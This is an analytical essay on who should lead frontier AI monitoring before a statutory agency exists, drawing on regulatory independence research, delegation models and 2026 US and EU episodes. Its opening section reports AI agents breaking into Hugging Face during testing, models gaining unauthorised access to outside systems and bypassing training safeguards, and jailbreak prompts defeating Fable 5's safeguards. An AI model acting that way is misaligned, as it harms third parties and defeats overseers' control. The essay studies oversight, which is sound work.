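# Who Should Lead Frontier AI Monitoring Before a Statutory Agency Exists: Government or Technical Experts

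## Why frontier AI is monitored without a dedicated agency

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the few companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and look for weaknesses in a computer network, and its developers learn much of what it can do only after training it. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee contrasted these models with single-purpose tools and warned that the most capable models are advancing faster than our ability to manage the risks. Because the frontier moves, anyone drafting a law has to choose a marker for it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would cover a system if its training cost more than $100 million in computing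 and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

A monitoring body is an organisation outside the developer's management that gathers information on frontier AI, tests models, investigates incidents and reports its findings. It can be a government office, a charity or a private firm. A statutory agency is a public body created by legislation that sets out its duties and powers. Several governments started monitoring before they had such an agency. The interim period runs from the start of monitoring until a statutory agency can use its powers, which can be long after the law is passed. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, but the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The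 EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

Outsiders want to monitor frontier AI because, in most places, each developer still decides whether its own model is safe enough to release. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, British MPs heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and that independent evaluators have no guaranteed access. Former employees described commercial pressures and contract terms that discourage staff from raising concerns. Much of the risk falls on people who had no say in the decision to release a model. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

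In the summer of 2026, a more specific worry arose about what companies' AI systems do before anyone outside has seen them. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps with little human direction. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that in July, while OpenAI was testing two of its models, more than 700 agents running on them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had prompted the models to pursue advanced exploitation, so the break-in is weak evidence of how an ordinary product behaves, but much better evidence that a company can lose control of a test. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relayed Euronews reporting that a recent Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September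 it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said in November that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing, and that her officials had learned of some cases from the press.

### What a monitoring body does

Monitoring consists of six functions, listed roughly in increasing order of the power a body needs to perform them when a developer is reluctant to help.

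1. Collecting information. Anyone can read what the companies publish and listen to employees who come forward. Full records of training runs, internal use and near misses exist only inside the company, which hands them over if it chooses to or if the law obliges it.
2. Testing models. Before release a model normally runs only on computers that the developer controls, so an evaluator needs the developer's permission or a legal right of access, and needs it early enough for the results to matter.
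3. Investigating incidents. An investigator wants logs, internal messages and interviews with staff, and wants them just when the company may be facing lawsuits and has most reason to hold back.
4. Publishing findings. A body that works only from public material can print what it likes. One that got inside by agreement has usually accepted some confidentiality, and needs either good terms or a legal right to publish what the company would prefer to keep quiet.
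5. Recommending changes. Advice is cheap to give and easy to ignore. It carries weight if the company must answer it in public, or if a regulator can turn it into an order.
6. Stopping a release. A company may agree to wait. If it refuses, only a public authority with legal powers and penalties can make it.

"Release" is a little narrow for the last item, because the break-ins of 2026 happened during testing and training. The British committee therefore wants a regulator that can pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a running service. Timing matters most with open-weight models, because anyone can download the numerical parameters that make them work, and an order to withdraw a model achieves very little once people have copied it widely.

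### What a statute adds

The clearest addition is the power to compel companies. Since August the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents, access models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euronews reported that officials had found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered about the summer's incidents insufficient. On 6 November the officials asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações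 da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

A body without such powers can ask the same questions, but it cannot make a company answer them. The British MPs made this point about the UK's AI Security Institute, a research body inside a government department. They wrote that as long as cooperation is voluntary, the institute cannot count on seeing new models before release or hearing about incidents, and companies need not act when they disagree with it about a model's safety. Such disagreements are the hard case for voluntary cooperation, because a company has little reason to refuse a test it expects to pass.

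Requiring companies to disclose information also has limits. They can disclose only what they know, and according to Virkkunen, they did not always know the answers. Regulators may also be unable to check the answers they receive. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which civil society groups and researchers complained that the Act's most demanding obligations rely on developers' own declarations, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

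A statute can also secure a budget, through a levy on the industry or a standing grant. Without a statute, a monitoring body's funding depends on the government of the day. The British government promised its institute an extra £120 million in October 2026, but a later government could withdraw it. Legislators can also create powers without funding the staff to use them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that judged the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

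Legislation can also impose duties on both developers and the agency. Under the AI Act, developers of very capable models must use external experts to test them and must report serious incidents, so officials learn of events they would not have known to ask about. A legislature can likewise require the agency to investigate, publish and report back to it, whereas an interim body is usually freer to ignore problems.

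Finally, a statute gives judges a text to measure the agency's decisions against, and gives companies a way to contest orders they think are unlawful. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes two occasions in the summer of 2026 when the Trump administration, which publicly opposed AI regulation, improvised restrictions or delays on access to new models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Officials may have been right both times, but Congress had written no frontier AI statute that the companies or a court could use to determine when the government was allowed to do this.

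### Why legislation lags

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had left committee in Congress by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. President Trump remained opposed to regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Part of the resistance comes from a fear of slowing American companies in their race with China, and part from committee leaders' wish to protect their jurisdictions. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a single panel on AI for the latter reason. Senator John Hickenlooper, who wants such a panel in the Senate, conceded in WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* that "There's a perception that we haven't done anything", three years after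 Senate Democrats set up a working group.

Disagreement over state laws is another obstacle. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on the oversight of frontier AI, would bar states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote the bill with Republican Jay Obernolte, now wants a federal minimum that leaves stricter state laws in force. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

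The elections of 3 November gave the Democrats control of both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They can set the agenda but are well short of the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a presidential veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) treats the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

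The subject also makes laws slow to draft, and laws drafted quickly can leave gaps. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, but it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it defines an incident as something that happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is a deliberate attack on one's own system to find its faults). The breach began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might well not cover it. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises a similar question about whether Europe's AI Act covers a model that escapes from its testing environment.

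### The position in December 2026

American states have moved ahead of Congress. *United States*, a overview of the new rules by the lawyer Tam, describes laws in California, New York and Illinois, and a narrower one in Connecticut on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. At the federal level, the Commerce Department has a testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which works by voluntary agreement. Since the autumn there has also been a voluntary Accord between the White House and six companies, and a presidential task force called the Super Intelligence Force. At the start of December, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a Cabinet committee on AI and asked the companies to be transparent and work with the institute. The official account of his remarks, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, contains no promise of a frontier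 AI bill.

| Jurisdiction | Legal position | Developments since October |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, with enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | Further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute, but no frontier AI statute | More money for the institute; MPs call for a bill and a separate regulator; new Cabinet committee |
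| United States, federal | No frontier AI statute and no dedicated agency | Democrats win both chambers; FRONTIER Act under revision |
| United States, states | California SB 53 in effect since January 2026; New York RAISE Act from January 2027; Illinois SB 315, with annual independent audits from 2028 | Tam gives these dates in late November |

The EU has left the interim period for general-purpose models. Britain and the US federal government are still in it, with no date for its end.

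The choice between government and experts, as usually framed, leaves out the AI companies, which hold the models, logs and computers and employ most of the people with first-hand experience of building such systems. Baird (2026), a former adviser to a US commerce secretary, describes the engineers, researchers and executives who build AI as those who "understand the technology best" in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*. Company leaders have also proposed how they should be overseen. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency with the power, from the day it opens, to block releases. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wants an international forum led by the United States. Critics quoted by Axios fear that rules shaped by the companies would entrench the largest firms. Officials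 and academics who test a model by agreement have only the access the company grants them.

Until a statutory agency can use its powers, who should run frontier AI monitoring: officials who answer to elected leaders, technical experts outside government, or a body that divides the decisions between them? How much would the companies still decide under each arrangement?

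## Leadership, expertise and independence

Running a monitoring body involves several decisions, and one person need not make them all. Economists call the authority to make such a decision a control right. For a body that monitors frontier AI, seven control rights matter:

1. Appointing and removing the director and senior staff.
2. Paying, which means deciding how large the budget is and whether it continues.
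3. Setting the agenda: which companies, models and risks to examine.
4. Obtaining access to models, logs and employees, by negotiation or by legal demand.
5. Judging the evidence: what the results show, and how confident anyone should be in them.
6. Publishing: what the public learns, and when.
7. Acting: ordering a change, a delay or a halt, or persuading the company to agree to one.

A body can monitor AI models without having the authority to decide what it tests or reports. For example, its scientists may test a model that a minister selected, for a report that the minister will edit.

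In a government-led body, officials who answer to elected leaders hold most of the control rights, regardless of who does the technical work. In an expert-led body, most of the rights belong to people who are chosen for their technical competence and are outside the government's chain of command. A hybrid divides the rights between government, experts and sometimes industry. Counting rights gives only a rough classification, because some matter more than others and one can weaken another. For example, a director whom a minister can dismiss at will does not fully control publication, even if the founding document grants that right.

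### Fifty scientists and three employers

A body can employ many experts without being led by them, though the two are easily confused. Fifty scientists who know how to test frontier models could work first in a ministry, then in a charity, and then in a body funded by AI companies, with the same skills, methods and computers in each. None of these employers would have statutory backing.

| Control right | Ministry | Charity | Company-funded body |
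|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint and remove | Minister | Trustees | Board, perhaps with company members |
| Pay | Government | Donors | AI companies |
| Set the agenda | Minister, with advice from the scientists | Trustees and director | Board |
| Obtain access | Officials negotiate | Director negotiates | Membership contract may promise it |
| Judge the evidence | Scientists, but the minister can overrule them | Scientists | Scientists, under the board's rules |
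| Publish | Minister | Charity, within its confidentiality agreements | Board, within its charter |
| Act | Ministers, with whatever powers they already have | Government or company; the charity can only recommend | Each company, unless it has agreed to be bound |

If the monitoring staff move from the ministry to the charity, the charity appoints and pays them, sets the agenda, makes the judgements and decides what to publish. Ministers keep the power to act. Access hardly changes, since the companies can refuse either employer, although a ministry can offer them classified information about threats and a charity usually cannot.

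When the scientists move again, the companies start paying them. The companies may also control appointments and the agenda, depending on who sits on the board. Access may well improve, because a company can promise it by contract as a condition of membership. The scientists still judge the evidence, but their next budget depends on the firms whose models they are judging. If the companies control the board, neither government nor experts lead the body, even if its staff are distinguished.

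Existing organisations fit the same scheme. Britain's AI Security Institute is staffed by experts and led by the government, as was its forerunner, the Frontier AI Taskforce. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, is closer to the charity.

### Independence from ministers and from companies

Independence means freedom from direction by a particular party, so a claim that a body is independent is incomplete unless the party is named. Scientists at a charity, for example, do not take direction from ministers but may depend on a few donors. Scientists at a ministry take no money from AI companies but can lose their jobs after an election.

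Political scientists have mostly measured independence from politicians. *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi 2005) scores 106 regulators in seventeen West European countries from 0 to 1 on how independent their governing rules make them. The score averages five components: the position of the agency's head, the position of its board, its relations with government and parliament, its financial and organisational autonomy, and its regulatory powers. For example, a regulator gets full marks for term length if its head serves more than eight years, and none for job security if the appointer can dismiss the head at will. About a fifth of the regulators scored 0 because a ministry did the regulating itself, and none scored above 0.83.

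For source of budget, Gilardi's index gives full marks to an agency funded by fees from the industry it regulates and zero to one funded by the government. That makes sense as a measure of independence from ministers, but it would also give the fifty scientists the top score for funding if the AI companies paid them. The index also scores regulatory powers and gives nothing to a body that can only advise. An advisory charity wholly free of ministers would therefore lose a fifth of the available marks, even though lacking powers doesn't make it dependent on them.

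Gilardi found that regulators of telecommunications and electricity were on average about twice as independent as regulators of medicines, food safety and the environment. He argues that governments give up control when they need investors to trust their promises. A company that has built a power network cannot undo the investment if a later minister changes the rules, so it wants a regulator that ministers do not control. Governments have less need to reassure investors when they are protecting the public from a hazard, and frontier AI monitoring looks more like that kind of work. A government may therefore have little reason of its own to make an AI monitor independent. There are exceptions to the pattern, as Sweden's medicines regulator scored 0.69 for independence and Spain's electricity regulator scored 0.44.

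Formal rules may not describe what happens in practice. Hanretty and Koop, in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, criticised the earlier indices and built a new scale from data on 175 agencies worldwide. To measure actual independence, Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, used the careers of 321 chief executives at 87 West European agencies. They recorded how often an agency's head changed within six months of a change of government and how quickly heads turned over overall, and treated frequent changes as a sign of political control. In Portugal, for instance, the government declined to reappoint the head of the competition authority after he quarrelled with ministers over his measures against former state-owned utilities.

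Agencies with stronger formal protection were more independent in practice, once the researchers allowed for differences between countries. The effect was modest, and the rule of law (roughly, how far a country's politicians respect courts and legal limits) mattered much more. For example, German regulators have low formal independence on Gilardi's index, yet Hanretty and Koop rated the German financial regulator far more independent in practice than its Greek counterpart.

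Even this modest effect warrants caution. The simple correlation between formal and actual independence was only 0.03, so the link appears only after statistical adjustment. The link also weakened when Hanretty and Koop allowed nine or twelve months, instead of six, for a new government to replace an agency's head. Finally, turnover is an indirect measure of independence, because a chief executive may keep the job for years by being obedient, although they found little sign of this among the longest-serving heads.

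This evidence has mixed implications for an interim body, which has few formal protections. A government with a habit of leaving experts alone may do so without a statute. Where the habit is weak, a clause in a founding document will do little to protect them. For example, President Trump recently ordered the heads of American agencies that Congress designed to be independent to align their priorities with his administration's policy goals, and placed the agencies' cost-benefit analysis under oversight, according to *The Sad Myth of Independent Agencies*, a commentary from the think tank AEI.

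None of these figures measures independence from industry. Hanretty and Koop left it out as a separate subject, but noted that earlier research had suggested an agency that relies on the companies it regulates may find it easier to resist politicians. Unlike an electricity firm, a frontier AI company can put pressure on an evaluator by withdrawing the model it wants to test. An assessment of an AI monitor's independence from industry should therefore cover its terms of access as well as its funding sources.

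### What counts as capture

Capture is a persistent shift in an overseer's decisions towards the interests of those it oversees. Critics use the word freely, but Engstrom (2013) objected that a claim of capture makes no sense unless the critic first defines the public interest, because otherwise nobody can say what the decisions have shifted away from.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, turned that objection into a test. A person who alleges capture should:

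- state what the public interest required, in terms specific enough to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry intended the shift and took action that plausibly caused a good part of it.

Benefiting from a decision gives a company a motive, but that is not enough to satisfy the test. Carpenter and Moss give the example of Richard Olney, a lawyer who soon became US attorney general. In 1892 he wrote to a railway president, advising him not to seek repeal of the law behind the federal railway commission, and predicted that the commission would come to share the railways' view. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as evidence of capture, although it shows only what one interested man expected to happen.

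*What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review in New Rambler Review, called Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture exceptionally demanding. Carpenter and Moss could name only one American agency that comes close to meeting it, the board that once controlled entry to the airline business, and even there they found the proof of intent incomplete. An AI monitor can make the definition easier to apply by announcing in advance which models it will test, which results would worry it and when it will publish. If it later drops a test or delays a report, outsiders can compare the change with the original plan, though they would still need evidence that a company was behind it.

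Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation but still leaves the public better off than without it, and strong when the public would do better to abolish or wholly replace the regulation. By that standard, proof that companies have some influence over a monitor is a reason to repair it, but not necessarily to close it. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish capture that keeps competitors out from "corrosive capture", in which firms get rules or enforcement weakened. A monitor that issues no licences has little power to keep competitors out, so corrosive capture is more likely, for example through an easier test or a late report.

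Overseers may also come to think like the industry, since almost any AI monitor will recruit from the companies or work beside their staff. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, a shared outlook is capture only if firms deliberately produce it for their own benefit. Scientists could therefore lean consistently towards or against the companies without having been captured. Economists call this "bias", and they have a way to compare the harm it does with the harm done by ignorance.

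### When a government should let the expert decide

Suppose a government must choose how long to delay the release of a powerful model. If the right delay is *x* and the government chooses *a*, its loss is (*a* − *x*)², so a four-month error causes four times the loss of a two-month error. The government does not know *x*. If it decides alone, its best choice is the average of the possible values, and its expected loss is their variance, σ², which measures the government's uncertainty.

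An expert knows *x* but prefers a delay of *x* + *b*, where *b* is the expert's bias. An expert who decides will always choose *x* + *b*, which gives the government a loss of *b*². The government should therefore delegate when *b*² is smaller than σ², that is, when the expert's bias is smaller than the government's typical error.

*The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000), a study of financial advisers, works through a standard version of this model in which the right decision is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The variance is then 1/12, so delegation beats deciding alone as long as the bias is below 1/(2√3), about 0.29. If 0 stands for no delay and 1 for a delay of twelve months, the limit is a bias of about three and a half months. This generous limit explains why a government that knows very little may do well to hand a decision to people it disagrees with.

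Governments usually prefer to consult experts but make the decision themselves. An expert who wants longer delays has a reason to exaggerate, and a government that knows this will discount the advice. Ottaviani, following earlier work by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, shows that the government can then believe only vague advice. Suppose the expert always wants a delay two months longer than the right one. The most informative message the government can believe is whether the right delay is shorter or longer than two months. It responds with a delay of one month in the first case and seven in the second. An expert who knows that the right delay is exactly two months would like four, which is equally far from one and seven, so the expert gains nothing by lying.

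Ottaviani's formulas give these results for a bias of two months:

| Arrangement | Result | Average squared error, in months squared |
|---|---|---|
| Government decides alone | Always six months | 12 |
| Government takes advice, then decides | One month or seven | 7 |
| Expert decides freely | Always two months too long | 4 |
| Expert decides, with a maximum of ten months | Two months too long, except near the maximum | About 3.1 |

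Once the bias reaches three months, advice carries no information, but delegation is still better than deciding alone until the bias reaches three and a half months.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that delegating is better than asking for advice in settings well beyond this example, provided the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the government's uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the delegator worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. This is a problem for a common compromise in which experts propose and ministers approve, because an expert who expects a veto has a reason to shape the proposal to avoid it. A cap on the expert's choice, as in the last row of the table, works better than full freedom because the government sets it before hearing from the expert.

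The form of the decision matters too, because a regulator often faces a yes-or-no choice on a release. In *Accept or Reject*, a later model of such choices, an uninformed decision-maker gets the same outcome from informative advice as from delegation. Given that result, the case for handing over the decision itself is stronger for questions with many possible answers, such as how long to delay a release or how many customers may use a model, than for a yes-or-no decision on release.

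### How well the model fits frontier AI

In the model, the government knows the expert's bias, but a real government choosing people to monitor AI does not, and it may be unsure even of the direction. Some researchers want development to slow sharply, while others think officials exaggerate the danger. Suppose an expert is equally likely to favour delays four months too long or four months too short. The average bias is zero, but letting the expert decide gives an expected squared error of 16, compared with 12 if the government decides alone. A maximum delay protects the government only against an expert who favours delays that are too long. A record of past judgements would help, but few AI monitors have had time to build a long one.

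The assumption that experts are fully informed also fails. Outside testers see only what a company shows them, and even the company may not know everything its agents do. Any uncertainty the expert still has adds to the error from delegating. If limited access lets testers remove only half of the government's uncertainty, the remaining average squared error is 6, and a two-month bias raises the total to 10. If they can remove only a quarter, the total is 13, which is worse than using no expert. A company that restricts access therefore weakens both the testing and the argument for expert leadership.

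The government can hire its own scientists, so the argument that experts should lead because they know more depends on how much more outside experts know than government staff. If the gap is small, expert leadership needs another justification, such as distrust of the minister's motives. Hiring scientists does not guarantee candid advice, however, because scientists inside a ministry, like those outside it, may disagree with the minister about how cautious to be and slant their reports accordingly.

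The model's least realistic feature is its single scale. A dispute over releasing a frontier AI model mixes technical questions, such as whether it can break into a hospital network, with questions about how much risk to accept for medical research or for a lead over China. Experts know far more than ministers about the technical questions. But they have preferences about how much risk to accept, like everyone else, and any difference from the government's preferences reflects bias rather than better information. Taken by itself, this favours a hybrid in which experts judge the evidence and officials decide what to do about it.

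The two jobs are hard to separate, however, because someone has to decide how much evidence of danger is enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. In *Strategic control and strategic communication*, Alonso (2009) studied a related problem in which two parties can divide control over connected activities. Sharing control can be best when the activities are complementary, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable, but it is never best when they are substitutes. Testing and enforcement look complementary, since a test result is more useful when somebody can act on it. Interchangeable tests of the same model look more like substitutes, so dividing them between officials and outsiders is harder to defend on this reasoning.

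Another problem with squared losses is that they treat a delay two months too long as exactly as bad as one two months too short. Anyone who believes that a premature release could cause a catastrophe will reject that symmetry, and will worry less about an expert biased toward caution than about one equally biased toward haste. Someone who thinks that delay mainly causes deaths by holding back useful medicine will worry more about the cautious expert. This disagreement is about values, so the formula cannot settle it.

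Finally, delegation helps only if the government sticks to it. Ottaviani's expert does better than an adviser because the government has committed to accepting choices that it would like to change once it sees them. Gilardi reports that scholars of central banks doubt that delegation makes a promise credible when a government can easily revoke the delegation. Before a statute exists, a minister may be able to overrule an expert body the first time it makes an unwelcome decision. If the experts expect this, they become advisers again, with the same reasons to exaggerate, and the average squared error in the example above rises from 4 back to 7.

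## What a body can do without its own statute

Until Congress passes a law on frontier AI, officials can use laws written for other purposes, such as controlling exports and protecting consumers. Experts outside government have no comparable legal powers, so they rely on agreements with the AI companies and on how customers, investors and officials respond to published findings.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

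President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The partners may receive the model well before the public does.

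Trump had abandoned a draft with a 90-day window the month before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Both the threshold and the assessments concern cyber capabilities, so the framework would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

Section 3(c) of the order provides only that nothing in that section authorises a licence or clearance requirement for new models. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws and adds that the order creates no rights anyone can enforce in court. A company that faces a licence requirement under another law therefore cannot use the order to resist it.

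A president can issue such an order in a day, and he or a successor can revoke it just as quickly. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) notes that Trump, on his first day back in office, rescinded a Biden-era requirement that companies submit safety tests to the government. That requirement was based on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law whose information-gathering powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

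Officials completed the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

### Testing agreements

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, announced its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it had renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. In the official announcement, reproduced in OrangeSlices AI's *DOC NIST's CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI promises joint research and evaluations before deployment.

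The 2024 agreements were memoranda of understanding, which usually record what each side intends to do without letting either sue to enforce it. Officials can sign one without asking Congress, and a company can decline. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that Meta had still not signed by 24 June 2026, when the White House was publicly urging it to.

Passing a test also does not protect a company from later government restrictions. A person close to Anthropic told the Miami Herald that the company had tested Fable 5 with officials and received their approval before releasing it. The Commerce Department restricted the model three days after its release.

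### The restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable to the public with strong safeguards against misuse, and gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the dispute to researchers at Amazon, who found prompts that bypassed Fable's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

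| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence before any foreign national may use them; Anthropic turns them off for everyone |
| 18 June | Four members of the House, from both parties, question the legal basis and evidence |
| 23 June | An Anthropic customer sues the government |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts approved organisations, and Anthropic's own foreign staff, from the Mythos restriction |
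| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable returns to the public |

The US government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on a Friday and gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Lawyers at the firm Spencer Fane wrote in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It could not reliably check users' nationality in that time, so it shut down access worldwide, although the restriction applied only to foreigners.

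Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, officials have sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chip makers from supplying particular buyers in China, but never one this broad. The letter cited two sources of authority, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is an export regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

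Lawyers raised three main objections:

- Using a model over the internet may not be an export. A customer sends a question and receives an answer, but never gets the model's parameters or source code. Commerce had itself advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and a bill before Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked the power already.
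- The rule on military intelligence names particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign national in the world.
- The 2018 Act sets out a process of interagency review and public notice for identifying emerging technologies. The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed it, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026).

Commerce's answer to the first objection is that access can give away part of the technology, because rivals can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export merely because a skilled engineer might work out its source code. Mayer Brown accepts that the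 concern about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, given the models' reported hacking abilities. But that concern supports a control on particular buyers better than a ban on every foreigner.

The weak legal basis did not delay the restriction. Commerce threatened criminal and civil penalties in its letter, and Anthropic complied the same evening. The customer sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority, but the controls ended a week later. The 2018 Act also exempts export decisions from the usual court review of whether an agency acted reasonably, so a challenger has to show that Commerce violated the law or the Constitution. In practice, only Commerce could undo the restriction quickly.

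The evidence behind the restriction is also disputed. Anthropic reported that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the single exploit. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could check. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the Commerce Department restricted a model whose safeguards its own testers rated highly, and the right to judge the evidence was separate from the right to act on it, even within one department.

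The controls ended through negotiation. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, to develop release procedures with the government and to report malicious activity. In return, Commerce withdrew the licence requirement but reserved the right to reimpose it. Spencer Fane notes that the final letter contains no criteria for reimposing the requirement and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

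### How a request came to work like an order

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Unnamed sources cited by Tom's Hardware said that Lutnick warned Altman not to release it publicly without approval from government agencies. Two days later, OpenAI offered the model only to a small group of customers. It submitted their names to the government, which gave feedback, as Roytburg and Nolan describe.

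CAISI then ran further tests, while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced that the public release would take place on 9 July. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had approved the release. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing of releases was entirely up to the companies.

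The official may have been formally right, since OpenAI described the limited release as voluntary, although Altman told staff that it was not the company's preferred long-term approach. But the request was hard to refuse, because OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two best products overnight. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI turned critic, called the result an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules.

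Officials can make a request of this kind faster than they can issue an order, and it is harder to challenge because a court has no decision to review. Its strength depends on the company believing that an order could follow, so a ruling that Commerce cannot restrict remote access would weaken future requests as well as future letters.

### Procurement and consumer protection

A government agency can also require model testing, incident reports or access to logs in its contracts with suppliers, without waiting for an AI law. It can include these terms in new contracts at once, but changing an existing contract usually requires the supplier's agreement or a payment. The terms don't bind companies that don't sell to the government.

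The government can also refuse to buy from a developer. In February 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued to overturn the designation, and the case was unresolved in early June, according to Tom's Hardware. Just Security reported speculation that the June export letter was another move against Anthropic. The letter was vague enough to make that hard to rule out, so a monitor that relies on such powers may struggle to persuade outsiders that its decisions are about safety.

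Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* argued that the June order would have force only if Congress tied pre-release review to procurement or export rules. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export rules without waiting for Congress, though Congress could still give reviews a firmer legal basis.

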